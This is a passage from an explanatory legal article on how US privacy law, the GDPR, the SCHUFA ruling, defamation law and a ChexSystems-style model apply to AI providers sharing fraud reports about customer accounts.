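How a 1986 law applies to prompts is open to argument. An AI developer receives a prompt in order to answer it, so it is more like the recipient of a letter than the post office. A reseller that only passes prompts along is more like the post office. Whichever view a court took, a company would still have to keep its privacy promises to customers, because the FTC can treat breaking them as a deceptive practice.

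The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers account records as well as messages when they relate to an identifiable person. Hashing an email address does not necessarily exempt it from the GDPR, because a company shares the hash so that another company can recognise the person.

The GDPR allows a company to share personal data for a "legitimate interest", its own or someone else's, if the sharing is necessary and the person's rights don't outweigh that interest. The regulation's examples include preventing fraud and protecting networks. These conditions favour a narrow request about one account over a shared database of everyone any developer has suspected. Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences, which could include a file that labels people as fraudsters. A company that receives personal data from another must also usually tell the person within a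 month, unless doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes automatic blocking riskier. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score that led a bank to refuse someone a loan. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. When such decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, the GDPR allows them only in limited circumstances. So if Provider B closes every account that Provider A flags, A might be responsible for those decisions. Losing a chatbot subscription may not be serious enough for the rule to apply, but losing a tool someone uses to earn a living might be. A genuine review by B's staff would reduce the risk for both companies.

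### Liability for a wrong report

A business that loses its account because of a false report might sue the company that reported it. In the United States, the business could claim defamation if the report falsely stated that it had committed fraud. Many states protect statements made in good faith to someone with a shared interest in the subject, such as another company facing the same fraudster. A sender usually loses that protection if it knew the report was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The business could also claim that the sender deliberately interfered with its contract.

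Careful wording lowers these risks. The sender's logs can support the statement "This account sent 6,000 emails that imitate a bank's notices," but not "This customer is a criminal," since the customer could be a phishing-training firm like the one in the earlier example. The recipient is usually better protected than the sender, because its terms of service are likely to let it suspend an account on suspicion.

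American banks share negative reports about customers through ChexSystems, which collects information on accounts closed for reasons such as unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, customers can request their file and dispute mistakes, which ChexSystems must normally investigate within 30 days. A similar system for AI accounts would give a customer wrongly blocked by six providers one place to correct the error, though 30 days is a long time for a business to go without its account.
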